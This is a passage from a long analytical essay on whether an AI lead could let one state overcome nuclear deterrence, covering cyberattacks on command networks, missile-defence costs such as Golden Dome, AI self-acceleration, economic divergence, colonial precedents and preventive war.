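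Keeping a nuclear command network off the internet does not guarantee its safety. The Stuxnet worm, probably the work of the United States and Israel, got into an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges before researchers identified it in 2010. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's. To test software for an attack on a rival's command network, an attacker would likewise need a copy of the network, but it could copy only the parts it knew about.

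Testing a cyberattack on the rival's real network would be dangerous, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Staying inside the network until the day of the attack carries the same risk. The defender can also use AI to find and repair its own flaws, and a single repair might lock the attacker out without the attacker knowing. But according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems. This gives an attacker more software to target and may introduce new flaws.

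### What happens if the order never comes

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to fire.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the version deployed in 1985 left the final decision to officers in a bunker. By most accounts, losing contact with the leadership was one condition for launch. An attack that cut off that contact could therefore have helped trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

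A state without such arrangements is more exposed. If its crews need a code from the capital to arm their weapons, an attacker that cuts the link to the capital can stop them from retaliating until the link is restored.

### Why interception is hard

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for three to five minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for most of the remaining flight. The whole flight between Russia or China and the United States takes less than half an hour.

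In space, an interceptor has to tell warheads from decoys. A light balloon shaped like a warhead travels just as fast as a real one because there is no air to slow it down, and it costs far less than an interceptor. AI could help by combining data from many sensors, but rivals can keep their best decoys secret or stage misleading missile tests.

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. If it fired four at each warhead, it would run out after eleven. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, according to Lamb and Grego's *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). They add that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades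 without showing that it could intercept even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

An interceptor that hits a missile while its engines are burning destroys all its warheads and decoys together. To reach the missile within three to five minutes, the interceptor has to start from a low orbit, 300 to 500 kilometres up. But satellites that low circle the Earth constantly, so most are in the wrong place when a missile is launched. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes an official American estimate that it would take 7,800 interceptors to engage ten missiles launched together. If the defender fired two at each missile, it would need only 20 within reach, or one in 390.

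Missiles with faster-burning engines leave less time for interception, so stopping them takes even more interceptors. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report that puts the number at 1,600 or more for each missile of the newest kind.

### Golden Dome

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump ordered in January 2025, would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space would account for 60 per cent of that. The satellites would last only about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. The office concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

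The Pentagon puts the cost of the Golden Dome missile shield at $185 billion through 2035, but it has not published the design. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building". According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first stage would deter a limited attack by a country such as North Korea or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack meant to kill America's leaders. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add technology that is not yet ready.

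Golden Dome may never include interceptors in space. The Space Force awarded twelve companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop them, and *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) reports plans to test them in flight in 2027. But Guetlein told Congress in April that they might not be in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*. In November officials dropped several companies from parts of the competition for performing poorly at its first milestone, according to a Bloomberg report published by CNA as *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*.

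A small missile defense could matter more to Russia or China than its size suggests, because a country that had lost most of its weapons to a first strike could manage only a "ragged retaliation." Lamb and Grego include this among the limited attacks that some experts want to defend against. But one surviving submarine could launch 16 missiles, and the space interceptors in the official estimate could engage only ten at once.

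A shield against ballistic missiles would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. A state could also send an underwater drone into a port or smuggle a bomb overland, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in 2025. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a desperate state might even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory to try to cause a nuclear winter that would harm everyone. Interceptors could not prevent such a detonation, though few rivals might believe the threat.

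### Whether automated engineering could reverse the costs

Missile defence has mostly failed because the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a cost-exchange ratio of 10 to 1 in the attacker's favour. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would pass to the defender. A state planning a first strike could then afford to intercept the missiles it failed to destroy.

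This argument depends on AI doing most of the engineering, administrative and legal work in aerospace. Pimpale bases his mid-2030s forecast on AI having improved at a similar rate in many fields, though he admits it is much further along in software than in mechanical or electrical engineering. The forecast is plausible but far from certain, since an AI-designed part that looks good on a screen may still have a fault that appears only in a flight test.

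That work must also account for most of the cost. Pimpale found that two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this for nothing, their costs would fall by about 50 to 70 per cent. To reach the tenfold reduction he expects, production costs would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

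He argues that much of production is desk work too, and that parts would become cheaper as their makers automated. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. The argument is good for specialised parts made in small numbers, but weaker for welding, fuel and test sites.

Even a tenfold fall in the price of interceptors might not be enough. In Pimpale's example, it would cut the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. The defender would gain the advantage only if the price fell further, and Pimpale uses a hundredfold fall to illustrate this. The real starting point may be much worse for the defender. The budget office estimates that each of the ten missiles requires 780 interceptors at $22 million each, or about $17 billion. If a rival could add a missile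 and silo for $100 million, the defender would spend 172 times as much. With interceptors at a tenth of the price, it would still spend 17 times as much.

This calculation is rough, because the number of interceptors may not rise in proportion to the number of missiles, and a much richer state might accept spending more on interceptors than its rival spends on missiles. It could also destroy many of the new silos on the ground for less than it would cost to intercept their missiles. The rival's costs may also fall, though Pimpale assumes they stay the same because the rival lacks comparable AI. A rival only a year or two behind could soon use AI to make cheaper missiles and decoys.

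The leader would also have to finish the shield before the rival could respond. AI may need only days to design the interceptors, but factories would still have to make them, crews would have to test them, and rockets would have to launch thousands of them in full view of other states. Winter-Levy expects such large, visible construction to give rivals time for countermeasures. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) think Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

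Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that nuclear forces also change slowly. Even modest changes to an American warhead typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A rival that needed new submarines might therefore be too late, but decoys and extra launchers would take much less time to add. The objection that rivals would have time to respond is strong against a shield of thousands of satellites and weaker against software that a state could install without anyone noticing.

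### How the chances combine

An attacker needs near-perfect reliability against a large arsenal. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, it has a 60 per cent chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 10, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 100. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, it needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each. In the earlier example, a conqueror could accept at most a 0.7 per cent chance of devastating retaliation (*q*). If any surviving weapon counts as devastating, the conqueror needs about a 99.993 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 weapons.

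Attacking the command network and intercepting missiles would ease this requirement. Suppose half of the surviving crews never receive the order, and interceptors stop 80 per cent of the weapons that are fired:

| Attack on 100 weapons | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| First strike alone | 5 | 0.6% |
| First strike and attack on the command network | 2.5 | 8% |
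| First strike, attack on the command network and interceptors | 0.5 | 61% |

Three unreliable methods together can therefore give the attacker a better than even chance of escaping retaliation, though it would still face a 39 per cent chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory. Modest improvements from AI in all three methods could matter more than a large improvement in one.

In practice the outcomes would be linked. One kind of decoy that fooled the attacker's software might save dozens of launchers, while a successful attack on the command network might stop every crew at once. In the extreme case, the first strike destroys all 100 weapons 95 per cent of the time and none of them the other 5 per cent. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of complete success rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent. The attacker also has a 5 per cent chance of facing the whole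 arsenal, about seven times the risk that the conqueror in the earlier example could accept.

Linked outcomes also make the attacker's confidence harder to justify. A hundred independent successes in exercises would be good evidence of how the next attempt would go, but poor evidence of whether there is a hidden flaw that appears only in war. Leaders may underestimate that danger because, as Kimball points out, people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

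### Whether a few surviving weapons are enough

Nuclear strategists disagree about the value of destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says most academic specialists consider two states mutually vulnerable as long as each can devastate the other after suffering a first strike. On this view, trying to destroy Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless and dangerous, because even if 90 per cent were destroyed, the remaining 10 per cent could still ruin the United States.

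The American government has long favoured damage limitation, preparing to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer reach their targets. Its supporters see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also argue that a rival is more likely to believe American threats if it thinks the United States could limit the damage. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, was persuaded that an attack with five weapons would be extremely different from one with 300.

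Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. For a government that believes nuclear war is about to start anyway, losing two cities instead of 20 is an enormous gain, but a would-be conqueror has to compare losing two cities with losing none. Suppose each weapon that gets through does 100 in damage, equal to the value of the whole territory in the earlier example. With all three methods working together, an average of half a weapon gets through, so the expected damage is 50. That exceeds the conqueror's expected surplus, which was only 7, or 35 if victory was certain, so conquest would be a net loss even with full credit for every weapon stopped.

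A state that could limit the damage from retaliation to a few cities might still use threats to win concessions without a war, by convincing a rival that it was willing to fight. Winter-Levy says that how much damage a state will accept is a political question, because it depends on the leaders and on what is at stake.

### What would change the judgement

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will probably not destroy the ability of major nuclear states to retaliate. An attacker would have to defeat submarines, launchers, silos and command networks at the same time, with no full test beforehand, while the defender only has to keep a few weapons usable. Many of the defender's countermeasures need no advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect other kinds of superiority to have limited effect against a state that can still retaliate. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States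 and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes.

They also doubt that a leader with a chance to disarm a rival would necessarily take it. The United States did not launch a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union when only the United States had the bomb. This is fairly weak evidence about a state that could disarm a rival completely, because the United States had only a few dozen bombs in 1948 and could not have been sure of winning.

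Their judgement depends on rivals adapting at least as fast as AI progress turns into a military advantage. They would revise it if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, or if a threatened government responded too slowly for political or bureaucratic reasons. Even then, they expect physical limits and slow military institutions to delay the leading state. A rival might have the least warning of a breakthrough in software that analyses intelligence the leading state already collects, because there would be no new satellites or factories to see.

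## Whether an AI lead could give one state a decisive advantage

Some writers expect AI to advance too quickly for rivals to adapt. They think the first state to build a sufficiently capable system could gain a decisive advantage over all the others, including nuclear powers.

### What counts as decisive

When a state has a decisive advantage, its chance of winning a war, *p*, is close to 1 and its war losses, *W*, are small. If its rival has nuclear weapons, the chance of devastating retaliation, *q*, is also close to zero. Writers on AI use similar terms for leads of very different sizes.

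The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the most demanding standard, defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state able to defeat any rival could still fall well short of this, because it would also have to rule the people it defeated. By the rule of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling a world of eight billion people would take about 160 million personnel.

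Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the narrower term "decisive military advantage" for the superiority that the first developer of superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might have over states without it. They say this advantage would require superintelligence to undermine nuclear deterrence and to produce a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match gradual progress with projects of their own. They assume both conditions, without arguing that either will be met, to show that a race to build superintelligence would be dangerous even then.

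*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only the monopoly is a decisive advantage in the sense used here. But subnuclear dominance could be enough to bring back conquest, because most states have no nuclear weapons and it would raise *p* and lower *W* against all of them.

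### The argument step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claim in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. He writes that the advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved fast enough. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". As an argument about conquest, it has five premises:

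1. AI systems do enough AI research to speed up their own improvement.
2. The same systems greatly speed up research on weapons.
3. The leader turns the new designs into working forces.
4. The lead lasts long enough to use, despite copying, theft and rivals' own research.
5. The leader is willing to use it for conquest.

The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. If each were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only about 33 per cent likely. Rivals might also try to stop the leader before it gained a decisive advantage.

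### Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI already helps with AI research, but progress can keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even as the easy discoveries run out.

AI software has recently doubled in efficiency roughly every six months, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. If the next doubling took six months and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the last, ten doublings would take about 27 months and make the software about a thousand times more efficient. If each took 20 per cent longer instead, the ten would take about 13 years. Two research groups, Forethought and Epoch AI, have estimated the returns to software research, and their estimates are consistent with either pattern.

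Direct evidence shows that AI helps to improve AI, but not yet that this has become a runaway process. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had sped up a calculation used in training its Gemini models, shortening training by 1 per cent. *PostTrainBench* (2026), by Ben Rank and colleagues, set AI agents the harder task of turning raw language models into useful assistants in ten hours on one chip. The best agent's models scored 23 per cent on average, compared with 51 per cent for the developers' own versions. The developers had far more time and computing power, so the comparison understates what agents can do, and agents have improved since. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early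 stage of self-acceleration.

The main reason for doubt is that experiments take computing power. An AI researcher can come up with ideas much faster than a person, but a company that already uses all its chips cannot run ten times as many tests. Eth and Davidson still think it plausible that full automation would make software progress three to six times faster.

### How large the leads are

In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. It is too early to test this fully, but the gaps researchers had measured by early 2026 were small. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In October 2025 it put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download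 and run, at about 3 months.

These figures compare released models on standard tests. Companies may have better unreleased models, and a follower can train a model to do well on tests without matching the leader elsewhere. Either would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The estimates also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

Even a short lead could matter a lot if AI greatly sped up weapons research. Suppose it made that research ten times faster, and a rival got the same AI seven months later. In those seven months the leader would do 70 months of ordinary research and the rival seven, so the leader would gain 63 months, or just over five years. Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. To gain 25 years in seven months, a leader would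 need to do research about 44 times faster. With a lead of two to three years, a tenfold speed-up would be enough.

According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This is weak evidence about weapons, because few AI researchers know how armies develop and test them. The Gulf War comparison also tends to overstate the leader's advantage, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and, as Biddle showed, fought badly.

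### Copying and theft

Followers usually advance faster than leaders because followers can see what has already worked. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests of mathematics and programming. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance improved as the model did more computing.

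A rival can also steal a model by copying its "weights", the numbers it learned in training, and then run it without repeating the training. Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to steal either the weights or the key algorithms unless American companies greatly improved their security. By his own account, the lead he considers decisive might therefore not exist. Rendall and colleagues cite others who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

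A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks, spying and imitation happen at an ordinary human pace. If the leader's research went ten times faster, a theft that took spies a year to arrange would deliver technology that was behind by ten years of progress at the old pace. The commenter also expects a state with better AI to be much harder to hack. The argument is good if the acceleration is very large, but it fails if spies keep their access, because they could continue to steal new versions.

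### From designs to fielded forces

The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, found in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Lockheed Martin won the main contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

AI could shorten design work far more than construction and testing. Suppose that design, paperwork and software take nine of the 12 years, and that AI does all of this ten times faster. If construction and physical testing still take three years, the weapon arrives after 3.9 years. A rival seven months behind in AI would then have its own version in production before the leader had fielded many. Robots might speed up construction and testing too, but building the robots would also take time.

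Cheap weapons take much less time to field, as Ukraine's drone makers have shown. Ukraine was fighting for survival, though, and armies at peace move more slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones within two years, under a programme called Replicator. According to press reports, the Pentagon had hundreds by the deadline.

Armies also have to learn how to use new weapons. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them better in 1940 by giving them radios and combining them with aircraft and motorised infantry. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that AI will affect armed forces much as electricity did, broadly and after a long delay. If so, the state that spreads AI best through its economy and army may end up ahead of the one that invents it.

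Software is the main exception, since a state can deploy a better hacking system or AI intelligence analyst on computers it already owns. A sudden lead is therefore more plausible in cyber attack than in submarines or interceptors. Such a lead could disrupt a rival's army for days or weeks, but the attacker would need forces ready to exploit the disruption.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also become dominant without attacking anyone, if AI made its economy grow much faster than all the others. It could then build more of everything, even if its weapons were no better. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay examines this route. His earlier *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year for the world economy.

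The table starts with two economies of equal size and shows how many times larger the leader becomes. In every case the follower initially grows at 3 per cent a year.

| Years | Leader grows at 30% | Leader grows at 6.8% | Leader grows at 30%, follower does too after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 105 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The 6.8 per cent rate comes from simulations by RAND, an American research organisation, in which adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Such growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but the leader would still need about 19 years to double its relative size. The last column shows that if the follower copies the technology after three years, the leader stays twice as large instead of getting further ahead.

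Forethought's main argument is that growth might speed up as an economy gets larger. At present, a larger output doesn't quickly produce more workers. If robots and software did all the work, a country could invest its output in more of them, which would produce still more. Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, and one country starts with twice the output of another, growing at first by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 10. After four years the larger economy would be six times the size of the smaller. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after five years, so it can only apply until land, energy or something else runs short.

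Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. It considers it possible for the United States to reach that share, noting that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

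The leading country would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Forethought considers the hardest part. Most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries, and American AI companies would compete to sell them advice. German workers, for example, might use that advice to build the first generation of new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales for years. It would probably also need to gradually end its reliance on foreign suppliers, because no country makes everything that advanced chips require. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely to come from a democratic alliance that extends today's export controls on chips, or from a small group that has seized power. He considers these conclusions tentative.

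Sytsma's RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) modelled the same contest between two blocs. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the income pays for more chips and data centres. Copying and slow investment work against these effects. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. In about half of them the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, while in about a fifth the gap tended to close.

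These shares are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the values Sytsma chose for one assumption. In 96 per cent of the runs with a hundredfold gap, he had assumed that a lead in AI technology tended to grow by itself. He drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values were positive, and any positive value makes the two economies diverge in his model. A range with fewer positive values would have produced far fewer runaway leads. The study is more useful for showing how much the results depend on this assumption. Strong restrictions on a leader already five times richer prevented the hundredfold gap in 12 per cent of cases when a lead in AI tended to grow by itself, and in 93 per cent when it did not.

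### Why wealth has not been enough against North Korea

Sytsma adds that a decisive economic advantage would not necessarily let a state compel others by force. North Korea is the clearest example. The combined output of the United States and South Korea is already a thousand times North Korea's, a lead that even the economy growing 30 per cent a year in the table would need about 30 years to build. Yet North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept building more despite heavy sanctions.

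North Korea could deter an attack even before it had nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a full war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in the first 90 days, according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* (1997). Seoul, with about ten million people, was within range of North Korean artillery. The United States would almost certainly have won, but *W* was too high.

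North Korea's survival is weaker evidence of what a lead in technology could do. A weapon that could destroy thousands of guns and every missile launcher in the first minutes of a war would remove much of what protects North Korea, though China might still intervene. James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that nuclear states will remain vulnerable to one another even after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people). If he is right, a poor state with a few well-hidden nuclear weapons could hold out against a much more advanced one.

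### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, and at the end of the war it had perhaps half of the world's manufacturing. It did not use these advantages for conquest. It granted the Philippines independence in July 1946. It did not force the Soviet army out of eastern Europe, and when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, it flew in food and coal. Some people urged a harder line, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

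Restraint is only part of the explanation, because the nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive advantage. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

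The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The bomb the Soviets built closely copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. But a state without the Soviet Union's large nuclear programme could have done little with the stolen plans.

American behaviour in these years is therefore modest evidence that a leading state may choose not to conquer, but it does not show what the United States would have done with 1,000 bombs and no Soviet army in Europe. A leading state may also prefer to dominate without conquering. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer its defeated rivals a deal in which it promises not to interfere in their affairs if they give up dangerous AI weapons. A less generous state could turn them into client states.

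### Colonial conquest

The colonial wars are a better guide to what states do when victory becomes easy. Europeans had traded on Africa's coasts for four centuries, but in 1870 they ruled about a tenth of the continent. By 1914 they ruled about nine-tenths. Daniel Headrick argues in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that technology explains this expansion. Quinine protected soldiers from malaria, steamboats carried them inland, and quick-firing rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat much larger ones.

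The gap was widest at Omdurman in 1898. A British-led army of about 26,000 met some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. In one morning, artillery and machine guns killed about 11,000 Mahdist soldiers, while 48 died on the British side. The Mahdist state collapsed within about a year. In 1903 a British-led force of fewer than a thousand, most of them African soldiers, took the capital of the Sokoto Caliphate, which ruled several million people in what is now northern Nigeria.

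In these wars *p* was close to 1 and *W* was very small, and governments that had shown little interest in the African interior a generation earlier competed to annex it. This counts against the idea that a state with overwhelming superiority would probably leave others alone. But European governments at the time treated the conquest of Africans as legitimate, and the victims had no nuclear weapons. The precedent therefore applies best to subnuclear dominance over states without strong allies.

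Hendrycks and colleagues compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors who overthrew the Aztecs. The comparison exaggerates the role of technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztecs drove him out of their capital the following year. After smallpox had killed much of the city's population, he captured it in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of local allies who wanted to end Aztec rule. At Omdurman, too, about two-thirds of the British-led army were Egyptian or Sudanese. Technology helped Spain and Britain win with few of their own troops, but they also relied on other people to do much of the fighting.

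Ethiopia survived the scramble for Africa because it obtained modern weapons in time. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. At Adwa in March 1896, his army of some 100,000 soldiers, many of them carrying those rifles, destroyed an invading Italian army of about 17,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. In 1935 Italy invaded again, this time with hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas. Ethiopia had almost no defence against either, and its capital fell in seven months.

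## What threatened states would do before they lost

Ethiopia in 1935 could not attack Italy's aircraft factories. A nuclear power that saw a rival pulling ahead in AI would have more ways to respond, and some of them would work best before the rival's lead was complete.

### Why a weakening state may fight early

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists often explain such wars with a commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong, nobody can make it keep the promise. Robert Powell formalized this logic in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

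Suppose two states divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in either period would cost each side 15, and the winner of a war in the first period would take everything in both. The weakening state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 200 − 15 = 105 to it. If it waits, its chance falls to 10 per cent, and a war in the second period would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 15 = −5. It would not fight then even if the rising state offered it nothing. Waiting could therefore be worth only 100, less than fighting now, even if the rising state gave up everything in the first period.

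Both states would gain from a deal. War is worth only 65 to the rising state, so it would rather keep 80 of the total 200 and give its rival 120. But it would have to give 20 of the 120 in the second period, when it would no longer have a reason to do so.

Nuclear weapons weaken the motive for preventive war. If an attack carried a 1 per cent chance of retaliation causing damage of 1,000, fighting would be worth only 95, and a large enough concession in the first period would prevent war.

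A leading state whose advantage is temporary faces similar pressure. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the first state with artificial general intelligence might start a war of conquest before its rivals had it too.

Germany's generals favoured war in July 1914 partly because they expected Russia's army to be too strong by about 1917. Governments have usually been more cautious about attacking nuclear programmes. American officials considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government attacked. Israel did bomb reactors in two countries without nuclear weapons, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in a third, Iran, in June 2025.

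Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

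### Whether the leader could promise restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could prevent such an attack by showing that it would not use an AI lead to threaten other states' survival. They see two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation, might matter little to a state with overwhelming power. A government's intentions may also change when new leaders take office or when domination becomes possible.

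One of their suggestions is to give American AI models a rule to respect other states' sovereignty. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the models would also have to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule, which the US government might not accept.

Patell and Guest conclude that promises would be hard to believe if a rival was certain the United States would gain a decisive lead, but easier to believe if it had doubts. In the example, if the rising state gives up 80 now and its rival thinks there is an even chance that the rising state will later share equally, waiting is worth 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 105 to the rival. That is the same as fighting, so slightly more trust would be enough for peace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models two states choosing whether to race or pause, and includes a similar possibility called a "safe loss", in which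 a state loses the race but its rival leaves it unharmed.

### More weapons and faster launches

The least aggressive response to a threatened disarming strike is to give the attacker more targets. The attacker in the earlier example had a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100 of its rival's weapons in a first strike. If the rival had 200, each on its own launcher, the chance would be about 0.004 per cent. Putting more warheads on existing missiles helps much less, because destroying a missile destroys every warhead on it. Decoys also give the attacker more targets, and they can be cheaper than adding launchers or warheads.

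The main nuclear states are already free to expand their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in March 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In its 2020 report, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. In December 2025, it reported that the stockpile had been in the low 600s in 2024 and was on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

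This build-up is weak evidence that China is responding to AI. China was already building its new silo fields by 2021, before superintelligence was a major concern for most governments, and American missile defences and precision weapons were enough reason to build them. But the extra silos would also protect China against an attacker with better AI.

A state can also prepare to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads arrive. The Pentagon says China is developing this ability. Launching on warning makes an attacker's accurate warheads less useful, because they may hit empty silos, but it leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because a computer was running a training exercise. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly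 judged that a satellite report of five American missiles was false.

A government that feared losing its leaders might let more officers order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more countries might even build systems that would launch automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop them. They warn that such measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. North Korea has moved in this direction with a 2022 law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system.

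### Getting the bomb or stealing the technology

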